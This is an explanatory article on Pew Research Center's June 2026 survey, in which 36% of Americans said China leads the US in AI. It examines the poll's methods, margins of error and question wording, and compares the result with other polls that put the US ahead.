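# Pew's 2026 survey on whether China or the United States leads in AI

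## Background on the AI competition and on opinion polls

In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought that China was more advanced than the United States in developing artificial intelligence (AI) and 12% thought the reverse, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew interviewed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28 and published the results on July 23.

The competition Pew asked about is mostly between companies. On the American side, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models that they keep on their own computers. On the Chinese side, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others have released many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Governments influence the competition largely through hardware. The most capable models need large numbers of specialized chips, and US export controls bar Chinese developers from buying the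 most advanced ones. Chinese developers responded by finding ways to get more out of the computing power they had, as Gordon reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

### Events before and during the interviews

The first Chinese model to become big news in the United States was R1, from the start-up DeepSeek. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek published a paper on how it had built the model. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company claimed to match the leading American models while spending far less money and using far fewer chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia. On Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta fell. DeepSeek's chatbot had by then climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, according to *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (Aspan, 2025). The same day, President Donald Trump told American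 companies to treat DeepSeek as a "wake-up call" (*DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says*, DW, 2025).

Even so, many Americans had not heard of DeepSeek. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, showed 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of. Only 42% ticked DeepSeek, the only Chinese company on the list, compared with 74% for OpenAI and 96% for Google. Just 1.8% ticked Moros, an invented company, so few people were clicking at random. The date of an event can therefore rule it out as a cause of a poll answer, since an event in July cannot explain an answer from June. The date alone shows little more, because respondents may not have heard of an earlier event, such as one from January 2025.

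The Trump administration made competition with China a formal aim of policy in its AI Action Plan. Officials unveiled the plan on July 23, 2025, according to the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), exactly a year before Pew published its figures. The opening sentence of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the introduction compares it with the space race, as the excerpts in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) show. The plan has three parts. The first covers faster innovation, mainly through lighter regulation. The second covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them. The third covers foreign policy: selling American AI to allies, enforcing the chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

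The White House wrote in the plan that the United States already led the world in data center construction, computing hardware and models, but that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid.

On June 10, 2026, twelve days before Pew began interviewing, Trump told reporters in the Oval Office, "We are leading China by a lot," according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He was answering a question about whether the government would take a stake in AI companies. The remark may have drawn little attention, since Trump was there to sign a law funding immigration enforcement and spent much of the session on the border, Iran and the coming elections. The index to the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing the Secure America Act and an Exchange With Reporters* (2026), lists AI among dozens of subjects.

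In June, Trump was repeating words he had used on January 21, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated half true. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that experts measured the American lead in months. The 12% who put the United States ahead were agreeing with a claim the president had been making for at least five months.

Americans could also have heard accusations that Chinese companies were stealing from American ones through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually larger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the Chinese companies were accused of distilling competitors' models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all Chinese companies, had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million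 exchanges with its model Claude, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The government made a similar accusation on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly from China, to copy American models, as described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These accusations could make either country seem ahead. Copying suggests that the original is better, but Kratsios also warned that the copies seem to match American models at a fraction of the cost.

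Two more warnings came during the week of the interviews. On Tuesday, June 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the United States as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain. Both remarks appear in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). People who answered Pew at the end of the week could have heard them, unlike those who answered on Monday.

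### Events after the last interview

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16, 2026, eighteen days after Pew's last interview. (Some reports give July 17, the date in Beijing when the news broke that evening in New York.) Moonshot claimed that K3 was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. According to Gordon, analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that strength until early 2027.

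The best-known accusation of theft came later still, on Wednesday, July 22. According to Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 and had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions. The Standard reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded". Respondents in June could therefore have known about the general accusation from February and April, but nothing about K3.

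Pew's respondents answered before any of the news about K3, but Pew published the results on July 23, the day after Kratsios's post. Trump said again that day that the United States was leading, and Seth and Quaggin reported his remark and the poll together in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. Because readers saw the 36% figure in a week full of news about K3, they could easily think the survey was taken after that news. Only a later poll can show whether K3 changed American opinion.

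### How the poll works

Pew Research Center is a nonprofit that studies public opinion. It grew out of the Times Mirror Center for the People & the Press, a research project that began in 1990, and has been a subsidiary of the Pew Charitable Trusts since 2004. The Trusts, a charity endowed by the children of an oil company's founder, provide most of the center's money. Pew says in *Our Funding* that the rest comes from other philanthropists and institutions, that none of it comes from a government or a political party, and that no funder chooses the topics. Pew publishes its questions and methods with the results, so outsiders can check the wording.

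Everyone Pew interviewed belongs to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of survey-takers whom Pew recruited by random sampling. This makes it a probability-based panel. In an opt-in panel, by contrast, people sign themselves up, and the pollster draws a sample from those who did. The company awareness survey by Alvarez and colleagues used an opt-in panel run by the polling company YouGov.

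Neither method produces a sample that matches the population exactly, so pollsters use weighting, which counts some respondents more than others until the sample matches known facts about the population. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample. Each of them then counts double, and everyone else counts for slightly less than one. If 30% of the young and 40% of the others name China, the raw result is 39% and the weighted result is 38%. Weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster knows and uses. If people who join survey websites follow technology more closely than others of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those traits will not remove that difference.

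Pollsters disagree about how much the difference between opt-in and probability-based samples matters. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to six online samples, three opt-in and three probability-based, with 29,937 adults in all, and compared the answers with figures already known from other sources. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that two of the opt-in samples were off by more than 6 percentage points on average. Slides from the polling firm Langer Research (2026) list further studies in which statistical adjustment did not reliably correct opt-in samples.

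Enns and Marshall (2026) take the other side in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Their argument has some merit, since many people whom a pollster invites at random decline, and those who accept have partly selected themselves too. Enns and Marshall work for a company that runs surveys of both kinds, and Pew runs a probability-based panel, so neither side is neutral. The dispute matters less than it might for the finding about China, because the two answers are 24 points apart and an error of 6 points on each would still leave China well ahead.

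The margin of sampling error is how far chance in selecting respondents may have moved a percentage in either direction, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample it is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. With p at 0.36 and n at 3,488, the margin is 1.6 percentage points. Weighting widens it somewhat, because counting some people more than others makes estimates less precise. Small groups have much wider margins. Among 350 respondents, a result near 50% could be off by about 5 points in either direction. The margin doesn't include errors caused by a question's wording or its answer choices.

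Pew's results depend a good deal on the answers it offered, because people could say they were "not sure" and 33% did. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the effect of such an option by asking 4,810 Americans online about eight political issues and offering "don't know" to a random half. The other half could still skip questions, but skipped only 10 of 19,240. Among those offered "don't know", 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip, including 38.5% on the estate tax. Average support for the more popular side was 58.8% with the option and 67.3% without it, and on three issues the option removed a majority. Among people who took a side, though, the balance between the sides usually differed by no more than 3 points.

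Some survey researchers avoid offering a "don't know" option because they think it encourages people who do have a view to skip the effort of working it out. Elkjær and Wlezien found signs of this on familiar issues, but their results suggest that on obscure issues, many people guess when they aren't given the option.

When people cannot say that they don't know, many seem to choose the middle answer. Pew Research Center ran an experiment in Australia in which people rated China's universities against those of other wealthy countries. The share who called them average was 47% without a "not sure" option and 33% with one, while the other ratings hardly changed. In Pew's question on AI, 18% chose the middle answer, that the two countries are about equally advanced. Had Pew left out "not sure", that share would probably have grown the most, though some of the undecided would surely have picked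 a country. A poll that forces a choice can therefore report quite different percentages from the same public. The ratio between the two countries, three to one for China in Pew's survey, is safer to compare across polls than the 36% itself.

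## What Pew asked and what Americans answered

Pew asked the question about China in Wave 195 of its American Trends Panel (a wave is one round of interviews). The research company SSRS conducted the interviews in English and Spanish. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, SSRS invited 4,069 panel members and 3,488 completed the survey, 3,362 online and 126 by telephone. Most of the other 581 (413 people) never logged on or came to the phone, and 166 quit before the end, many without answering anything. Pew removed the remaining two because their answers looked careless. Signs of carelessness include leaving many questions blank and always choosing the first or last answer.

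SSRS did a trial run on Monday, June 22, in which it invited 60 online panelists and conducted 11 telephone interviews. It invited all the other online panelists on Tuesday, June 23, the day of Bessent's warning, so nearly all the answers date from that day or later.

Pew has published the results of these interviews in installments. It released results on jobs and on chatbots for health advice in August, and Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) reported more on October 29 in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. The later releases draw on the same 3,488 people, interviewed in the same week in June, rather than on new surveys.

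### Who answered

The 86% of invited members who responded had already come through several rounds of selection. Since 2018 Pew has recruited members by mailing letters to households drawn at random from a Postal Service list of addresses and asking the adult with the next birthday to take a first survey. Only 12% take it. Of the people Pew then invites to join the panel, 74% agree, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when Wave 195 began in June. Multiplying the four rates (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86) gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, the share of people Pew first approached who would have responded if invited to this wave.

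The 3% response rate produces an error only if the people who drop out would have answered differently from the people who stay. Weighting removes the part of that difference that comes from traits Pew measures. Pew weighted this sample by age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, years lived in the United States, religion, internet use, volunteering, party, and whether and how people voted in 2024.

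Weighting raised the Republican share of respondents who support or lean toward one of the two main parties from 45% to 48%. Republicans were 13 points less likely than Democrats to name China as the leader in AI, so correcting for party alone lowered the share naming China by only about a third of a point.

Weighting cannot correct for differences in traits it leaves out, such as a stronger interest in technology among people willing to take surveys repeatedly. Such a difference could have moved the 36% somewhat, but it would have to be very large to put the United States ahead, because China led in every group for which Pew published a result. Its lead was 13 points among men and also 13 points among Republicans.

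### The question and its place in the survey

The question in Pew Research Center's questionnaire, *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), begins "Overall, when it comes to developing artificial intelligence (AI), do you think..." Respondents could pick the United States or China as "more advanced", call the two "about equally advanced", or choose "not sure".

Pew rotated the first two answers, so the United States came first for some people and China came first for others. People tend to favor the early options in a list they read and the late options in a list they hear. Rotation spreads that tendency evenly across the two countries, so the order of their names cannot explain China's lead. "About equally advanced" always came third and "not sure" always came last, below a blank line on the screen. On the telephone, the interviewer ended by asking, "Or are you not sure?"

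The 33% who were not sure all chose that answer. When Pew Research Center offers "not sure" as an option, it counts skipped questions separately, according to the notes to its results, and fewer than 0.5% of respondents skipped this one. The next question, on how important it is for the United States to lead, had no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to pick a level of importance or skip the question.

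Pew Research Center asked about China near the end of a long survey about AI. The part of the survey released on August 19 shows that it opened by asking whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited or more concerned, and later asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The survey also asked people whether they used chatbots and, if so, whether they had asked one about symptoms, lab results or treatments. It then asked everyone whether chatbots help or hurt people who turn to them for support with loneliness, depression or stress, and how important it is for doctors to tell patients when they use AI. Pew released the wording of these health questions on August 25. The question about China followed a question about rich and poor countries and then the line "Just a few last questions..."

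The question came late in the survey, which may have affected the answers. Some people were probably tired by then, and "not sure" is an easy answer, so the 33% may be a little too high. People had also just been thinking about lost jobs, loneliness and inequality. That could have made them gloomier about AI, though it is hard to say whether this would make anyone more likely to name China. Pew did not vary the order of these questions, so nobody can measure the effect from this survey.

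The question order prevented one possible bias. Pew asked who was ahead before asking how important American leadership is, so the importance question could not have made people worry about falling behind before they compared the two countries.

### The answers

Pew Research Center found that 36% of Americans considered China more advanced and 12% the United States, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. (The figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

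Pew gives the margin of sampling error for the full sample as 1.8 points, which applies to a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. A simple random sample would need only about 2,960 people to have the same margin, since 0.25 × (1.96/0.018)² ≈ 2,960. This number, called the effective sample size, is smaller than the actual sample of 3,488 because Pew weighted the responses. For example, Pew invited every Asian American member of the panel to have enough of them for separate analysis, and then had to give each one less weight.

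With an effective sample of 2,960, the margin is 1.7 points for the 36% and 1.2 points for the 12%. The gap between them needs its own formula, because both percentages come from the same people. A respondent who switches from one country to the other raises one share and lowers the other, which moves the gap twice as far as either share. With p₁ for China's share, p₂ for the American share and n for the effective sample size, the margin for the gap is

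1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n) = 1.96 × √((0.48 − 0.0576)/2,960) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. China's lead of 24 points is about ten times as large as that, so chance in drawing the sample cannot have produced it.

Forty-eight percent of Americans said either China or the United States was ahead, and 75% of them named China. Including those who called the two countries equal, 66% expressed a view, and about 55% of that larger group named China.

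Pew also broke the answers down by gender, party and chatbot use. In the table, Republicans and Democrats include people who lean toward each party. The last column is calculated from Pew's rounded percentages.

| Group | Respondents | Margin (points) | China ahead | US ahead | About equal | Not sure | China's share among those who named a country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 3,488 | ±1.8 | 36% | 12% | 18% | 33% | 75% |
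| Men | 1,669 | ±2.7 | 31% | 18% | 22% | 29% | 63% |
| Women | 1,777 | ±2.6 | 41% | 7% | 14% | 37% | 85% |
| Republicans | 1,513 | ±2.8 | 30% | 17% | 20% | 33% | 64% |
| Democrats | 1,826 | ±2.6 | 43% | 9% | 16% | 32% | 83% |
| Chatbot users | 1,919 | ±2.5 | 36% | 16% | 20% | 28% | 69% |
| Non-users | 1,568 | ±2.8 | 36% | 9% | 16% | 38% | 80% |

Women were less sure than men, but those who named a country chose China almost six times as often as the United States, compared with less than twice as often among men. The share naming China differed by 10 points between men and women. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

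Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be unsure, at 33% and 32%. Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to name China, while Republicans were more likely to name the United States or call the two equal.

Chatbot users and non-users named China equally often. Users were 10 points less likely to be unsure, and more likely by the same amount to answer "the U.S." or "about equal". Pew's figures can't show whether using chatbots, most of which are American, raises people's opinion of American AI, because users also tend to be younger and Pew published no age breakdown for the question about China. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a separate Pew survey from February, found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and older.

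Pew did not publish results for combinations of these groups either, and some might look quite different. Republican men, for example, may be close to evenly divided. China's lead was 24 points among all adults but 13 among men and 13 among Republicans, or 11 points less in each case. If the two differences added up, China would lead by about 2 points among Republican men. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because men are more likely than women to be Republicans, so the two differences overlap.

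### Misreadings of the result

The 36% of Americans who think China is ahead are a plurality, not a majority. Nearly two-thirds gave some other answer. Pew's article and charts report this correctly, but the one-sentence summary Pew wrote for search results and shared links wrongly begins, "Most Americans see China as more advanced than the U.S." The same sentence was still on Pew's website in early November, in the list of related articles beside Pew's *The Gender Gap in AI*.

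It would have been correct to say that most Americans who had a view named China, by the calculation above, or that most Americans (54%) thought China was either ahead of the United States or about level with it.

Seth and Quaggin described the finding accurately in their news report the next day, writing "more than one-third of Americans" and also giving the shares who called the countries equal or were unsure. *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception*, by the market research company EMARKETER, gives the main percentages correctly but misreports a comparison by age. It says people aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as young adults to call American leadership "extremely important," but Pew's figure for that comparison combines "extremely" and "very" important.

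EMARKETER also suggested that strong and cheap Chinese models, including Kimi K3, were "likely reinforcing" what people thought. Pew did not test this, and K3 came out after the interviews.

The data behind Pew's chart also includes numbers that are not survey results. Copied as text, the row for all adults reads 12, 18, 36, 19 and 33, which adds up to 118. The 19 comes from a column labeled "Spacer", which Pew hides on its own page. In every row, the spacer brings the total of the first four numbers to 85, so that the "not sure" bars all start at the same place. A person or program that collects the numbers without looking at the chart could easily report that 19% of Americans gave a fifth answer.

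### Rich and poor countries

Just before the question about China, Pew asked what AI would do to the gap between rich and poor countries. It found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap and 7% expected AI to narrow it. Another 16% thought AI would not make much difference, and 25% were not sure.

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap (60% to 45%), and people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to expect one than those without (62% to 46%). Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to expect it than non-users (55% to 47%). Pew did not mention the United States or China in the question, so the answers do not show which countries people thought would gain.

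### What a single survey cannot show

Pew Research Center lists only one result for the question about China, from June 2026, so its data can't show whether the share who think China is ahead was rising, falling or steady before then. EMARKETER wrote that the perception of slipping American leadership could lead to calls for stricter regulation, but a single measurement can't show a decline. Pew has asked the survey's opening question, on whether AI makes people feel concerned or excited, for several years, so it could report in August that concern was growing among young adults.

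If Pew asks about China again with the same wording and a similar sample size, the 36% would have to change by more than about 2.4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The question's placement would also matter, because a result from the beginning of a survey on foreign policy would not be strictly comparable with one from the end of a survey on AI.

Pew has also not published any question about why people answered as they did. The breakdowns by gender, party and chatbot use show who was more likely to name China, but the differences between groups could have many causes. Other polls, some of which put the United States ahead, provide a little more evidence about people's reasons.

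Pew did not define "AI" or "more advanced". In February, Gottfried and colleagues had asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot. About one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Roughly similar shares mentioned images and videos, or generative AI and large language models (the technology behind chatbots). Smaller groups of 3% to 4% each thought of search engines, or of computers and phones in general.

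June respondents had just answered a series of questions about chatbots, so more people were probably thinking about chatbots than in February. Even so, one respondent may have been comparing ChatGPT with DeepSeek while another compared American robots with Chinese ones. "More advanced" could also mean having the best model or using AI more widely in factories and daily life. A person could reasonably name the United States on one of these and China on another, but Pew's question allowed only one overall answer.

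## Other polls of Americans, and why some put the US ahead

The London consultancy Public First published a poll six days before Pew began interviewing. In it, 51% of Americans said the United States was leading in AI, 24% said China was and 25% answered "don't know", according to Wilkins in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*.

The poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* both describe the question as about "AI capability and innovation". Neither article gives the question's exact wording or the number of Americans polled. If the sample were split equally among the countries, it would include about 1,200 Americans. Even with 200, the margin of sampling error on the 27-point gap would be only about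 11 points, so the exact number hardly matters for the ranking.

Wilkins presented these figures as bad news for the United States, writing that nearly half of Americans were "down on their own country's AI capabilities". But about half of those people had answered "don't know", which doesn't mean they had a low opinion of those capabilities.

Public First had found something similar in February, when it interviewed 10,289 adults online for the news organization Politico. At least 2,000 of them were American, and the rest lived in Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Politico's *Poll* reports that a majority of the Americans considered American technology, including AI, superior to Chinese technology, though it gives no percentage. It also reports that 63% expected the United States to remain dominant in the world for ten years. Because Public First conducted both polls, anything in its methods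 that favors the United States could have affected both, so they are weaker evidence than two polls by different companies.

### Polls with less clear results

The pollster Scott Rasmussen asked a question much closer to Pew's in an online survey of 1,000 registered voters, which RMG Research conducted for him on May 18 and 19, 2026. According to Napolitan News Service's *Mixed Views on Strength of U.S. Versus China* (2026), 33% said China was leading the world in AI research and development, 32% said the United States was, 17% called the two about equal, and 18% were not sure. The margin of error on the gap between the two countries is about 5 points, so the result was a statistical tie. Among Republicans, 41% named the United States, while Democrats named China over the United States by 39% to 25%.

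In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology, Gallup asked how the United States was doing in AI against "other countries", without singling out China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 12% thought the country was moving ahead in AI development, 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade. In 1965, nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space.

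Gallup interviewed another 3,152 adults for the same project in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers use, trust, training and jobs, and has no new figure on how the United States compares with other countries. It reports that 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. In Pew's interviews that month, a third of adults were still not sure which country leads, which suggests that the increase in self-reported knowledge did not settle the question.

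The Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) asked whether the United States was the best in the world, one of the best or not one of the best at several technologies important for national security, without naming a rival. On AI, 24% said the best and 52% said one of the best. More people called the country the best at satellites and rockets (34%), and fewer did so for robotics (18%) and computer chips (19%).

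The table lists these polls by date, with Pew's at the end.

| Poll | Interviews | Americans interviewed | What they compared | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Nationally representative sample of adults | US and "other countries" in AI development | Moving ahead 12%, keeping pace 34%, falling behind 22%, unsure 32% |
| Reagan Foundation | October 23–November 3, 2025 | 2,507 adults, by telephone and online | US and the world in developing and producing AI | Best 24%, one of the best 52% |
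| POLITICO Poll, reported by Politico | February 6–9, 2026 | At least 2,000 adults, online | American and Chinese technology, including AI | Majority rated American technology superior |
| Napolitan News Service | May 18–19, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters, online | US and China in AI research and development | US 32%, China 33%, equal 17%, not sure 18% |
| Public First, reported by Wilkins and Chen | Published June 16, 2026 | Part of a sample of more than 18,000 in 15 countries | US and China in AI capability and innovation | US 51%, China 24%, don't know 25% |
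| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults, probability-based panel | Which is "more advanced" in "developing" AI | US 12%, China 36%, equal 18%, not sure 33% |

Three of the polls asked people to choose between the two countries and published percentages. The share naming the United States varied much more (12% to 51%) than the share naming China (24% to 36%). Among people who named either country, 75% chose China in Pew's survey, 51% in Rasmussen's and 32% in Public First's.

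### Answer options

Pew let respondents answer "about equally advanced" or "not sure". Public First's three answers add up to 100%, so its respondents apparently had no way to call the countries equal. The numbers don't support blaming this difference for the conflict between the polls.

The extra answer option in Pew's survey should have lowered both countries' shares. The American share was lower than in Public First's poll, but China's was 12 points higher.

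If Pew had left out "about equally advanced" and everyone who chose it had picked the United States instead, China would still lead 36% to 30%. If "not sure" had also fallen from 33% to 25%, as in Public First's poll, and all 8 points had gone to the United States, the United States would lead 38% to 36%. That lead is still much smaller than the 51% to 24% in Public First's poll. Both assumptions are as favorable to the United States as possible, and some of those people would surely have chosen China.

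Rasmussen's poll is a more direct check because it offered nearly the same four answers as Pew's. Almost the same share called the countries equal (17% and 18%), and the 3-point difference in the share naming China could easily be chance. But 32% of Rasmussen's voters named the United States, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Rasmussen's voters were also 15 points less likely to be unsure, but that can't explain the whole gap, since adding all 15 points to Pew's 12% would bring it only to 27%.

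### Timing

The interview dates are an even less likely explanation. Pew started interviewing about five weeks after Rasmussen's poll and six days after Public First published. The share of Americans naming the United States would have had to drop by 20 points or more in that time to explain the results.

Opinions about national strength can change, but usually more slowly. Napolitan News Service reports that the share of voters who considered the American economy stronger than China's fell by 11 points between February 2025 and May 2026. Kimi K3 came out too late to affect any of these polls.

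### Wording

Gallup and Pew asked different questions, so Gallup's 12% does not confirm Pew's 12%. Someone who thinks the United States is ahead of Europe, Japan and India but behind China could reasonably tell Gallup that it is "keeping pace." Gallup also asked about movement, and a country can be losing ground while ahead or catching up while behind.

The Reagan Foundation's figure is easier to compare with Pew's, because anyone who thinks the United States is the best in the world at AI must also think it is ahead of China. In late 2025, 24% of adults called it the best, twice the share who put the United States ahead in Pew's survey eight months later. The 52% who answered "one of the best" could have put either country ahead if the pollsters had asked about China alone.

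Polls about worry over China don't directly measure which country Americans think leads in AI. Issues & Insights' *A ‘Sputnik Moment’?* reports on a poll of 1,478 adults that began on January 29, 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success sent American technology shares down. Sixty percent said they were concerned about China "potentially surpassing" the United States in AI, a phrase that implies the United States is ahead. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats (68% to 58%), although Pew later found Republicans less likely to name China as the leader. People may worry more about losing a lead if they believe their country has one.

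None of this explains the gap between Pew and Public First, since both asked about the United States and China, but their wording also differed in another way. Pew asked which country was more advanced in "developing" AI, while Public First apparently asked about "capability and innovation". Innovation suggests invention, which many Americans credit to their own country, while "developing" could also mean building and spreading a technology quickly. Rasmussen asked about "research and development", which is somewhere between the two in meaning, and his result was also between theirs.

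That pattern is suggestive, but three polls are too few to establish it, especially when they differ in so many other ways. Public First's poll also gives reason for doubt, because its respondents in Canada and Britain put China ahead. Its wording could therefore explain the American result only if it affected Americans differently. National pride could produce such a difference, but nobody has tested this.

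The POLITICO Poll's question differs more in meaning from Pew's. Respondents judged whether American technology was superior to Chinese technology, so people who prefer American phones and software could say yes and still think China is developing AI faster.

### Earlier questions in the survey

Rasmussen also asked voters to compare the two countries' economies and militaries. More voters thought the United States had the stronger economy (42% to 22%) and the stronger military (62% to 8%). The report gives these results before the one on AI. If the voters answered in that order, many had named the United States twice just before the AI question.

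This could have made respondents more likely to name the United States again, because American strengths were fresh in their minds, or less likely, if American AI seemed weak next to the American military. Pew's earlier questions gave people less reason to think about American power.

Another result from the same poll suggests that the AI answers would be fairly easy to influence. Rasmussen asked which country had more trade and investment in Latin America and Africa, a subject few voters follow. Overall, 30% named the United States and 27% named China, with 31% not sure. Republicans named the United States by 37% to 20%, while Democrats named China by 35% to 25%, similar to the lead they gave it on AI. But majorities of both parties named the United States on the military. When people know little about a subject, they seem to answer from a general feeling about how the country is doing,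 which earlier questions can change.

Public First's survey for the 15-country poll was mostly about AI, as Pew's was. It asked about trust in different countries' models and whether people wanted their data kept in their own country. So answering many questions about AI does not always lead Americans to name China as the leader, though the tone of the questions may matter.

### Differences between the samples

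A sample with too many men or Republicans would make the United States look stronger, but not by nearly enough to explain the other polls' results. No more than 18% of any group in Pew Research Center's published results put the United States ahead, so even an all-male sample would fall far short of 32% or 51%. Party balance cannot explain Rasmussen's result either, because a quarter of the Democrats in his poll named the United States, a larger share than in any of Pew's groups, including Republicans.

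Rasmussen interviewed only registered voters, while Pew interviewed all adults, but that difference does not explain the gap between their results. Even if 32% of registered voters named the United States and no unregistered adults did, the share among all adults would fall to 12% only if no more than about 38% of adults were registered (0.12/0.32 ≈ 0.38). Well over half of American adults are registered.

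This leaves differences that standard categories do not capture, such as those between opt-in and probability-based panels. The published descriptions of the Public First and Rasmussen polls omit the source of their respondents, but both polls probably used opt-in panels, as quick online polls usually do.

Public First also seems to weight by fewer traits than some other pollsters. Walkden (2026), in *New Polling for Google UK*, says Public First weighted a British poll by age, gender, region and socio-economic grade. Politico mentions age, gender and geography. YouGov (2026), which also uses an opt-in panel, weights its American samples by race, education, party and past vote as well. Public First may have used more traits than these descriptions list, and weighting by party would not have changed its American result much. But a pollster that weights by fewer traits relies more on its panel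 members being typical.

Some evidence suggests that Public First's American respondents were not typical in their attitude to AI. Slightly more of them felt positive about AI than negative, according to The Next Web. But the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which uses a probability-based panel, found at about the same time, in June and July 2026, that 18% of its respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years and 39% expected a negative one (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

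Among Annenberg respondents who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% were positive and 29% were negative. Public First's American respondents therefore looked more like these heavy users than like Annenberg's full sample. The two polls asked different questions, so this is only a clue, but one would expect this resemblance from a panel of people who signed up online to take surveys.

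Heavy AI use alone would not explain the difference between the polls, since even Pew's chatbot users named China more than twice as often as the United States. If Public First's panel caused the difference, its members must also have been unusual in some other way, perhaps in how they felt about their country.

A survey by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, suggests that Public First's respondents may be more confident about the United States in general. In the Carnegie survey, 47% of Americans said that China had already surpassed the United States in power or would do so within five years. In Public First's poll for Politico, 63% expected American dominance to continue for ten years, so at most 37% expected it to end sooner. Some people may interpret "power" and "dominance" differently. But if Public First's respondents are more confident about the country in general,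 the wording of a question about AI cannot fully explain their answers to it.

In Annenberg's February and March 2026 panel survey, by contrast, only 5% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", while 43% expected a negative one and 30% were not sure. That was the lowest positive share for any of the 13 subjects Annenberg asked about, below even privacy. Some respondents may have meant that AI would make the rivalry more hostile, whoever is ahead. Still, 5% is surprisingly low if half of Americans think their country is winning.

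The polls that recruited at random thus tend to be less favorable to the United States than the online polls that probably did not. But the type of panel probably accounts for only part of the difference. Public First and Pew differ by 39 points on the United States, while the worst opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 test were off by little more than 6 points on average. Errors could be larger, though, for an opinion that many people hold loosely than for the facts in that test.

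Careless respondents are another common problem in opt-in panels, but random clicking cannot explain these results. Random clicks spread evenly over the answers, so adding random clickers to Pew's sample could never lift the American share above 25% with four answers, or 33% with three. People who always click the first answer could raise it further, but only if the United States was usually listed first. Pew prevented this by rotating the answers, but the reports on the other two polls do not mention rotation.

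The remaining explanations are wording, earlier questions and differences between the panels' members, in some combination that may vary by poll. Rasmussen's voters named China about as often as Pew's respondents did. The main difference was that more of them named the United States and fewer were unsure. They seem to have been more willing to answer, perhaps partly because of the questions on the economy and the military. Public First's American respondents were also less likely than Pew's to name China, which a greater willingness to answer can't fully explain.

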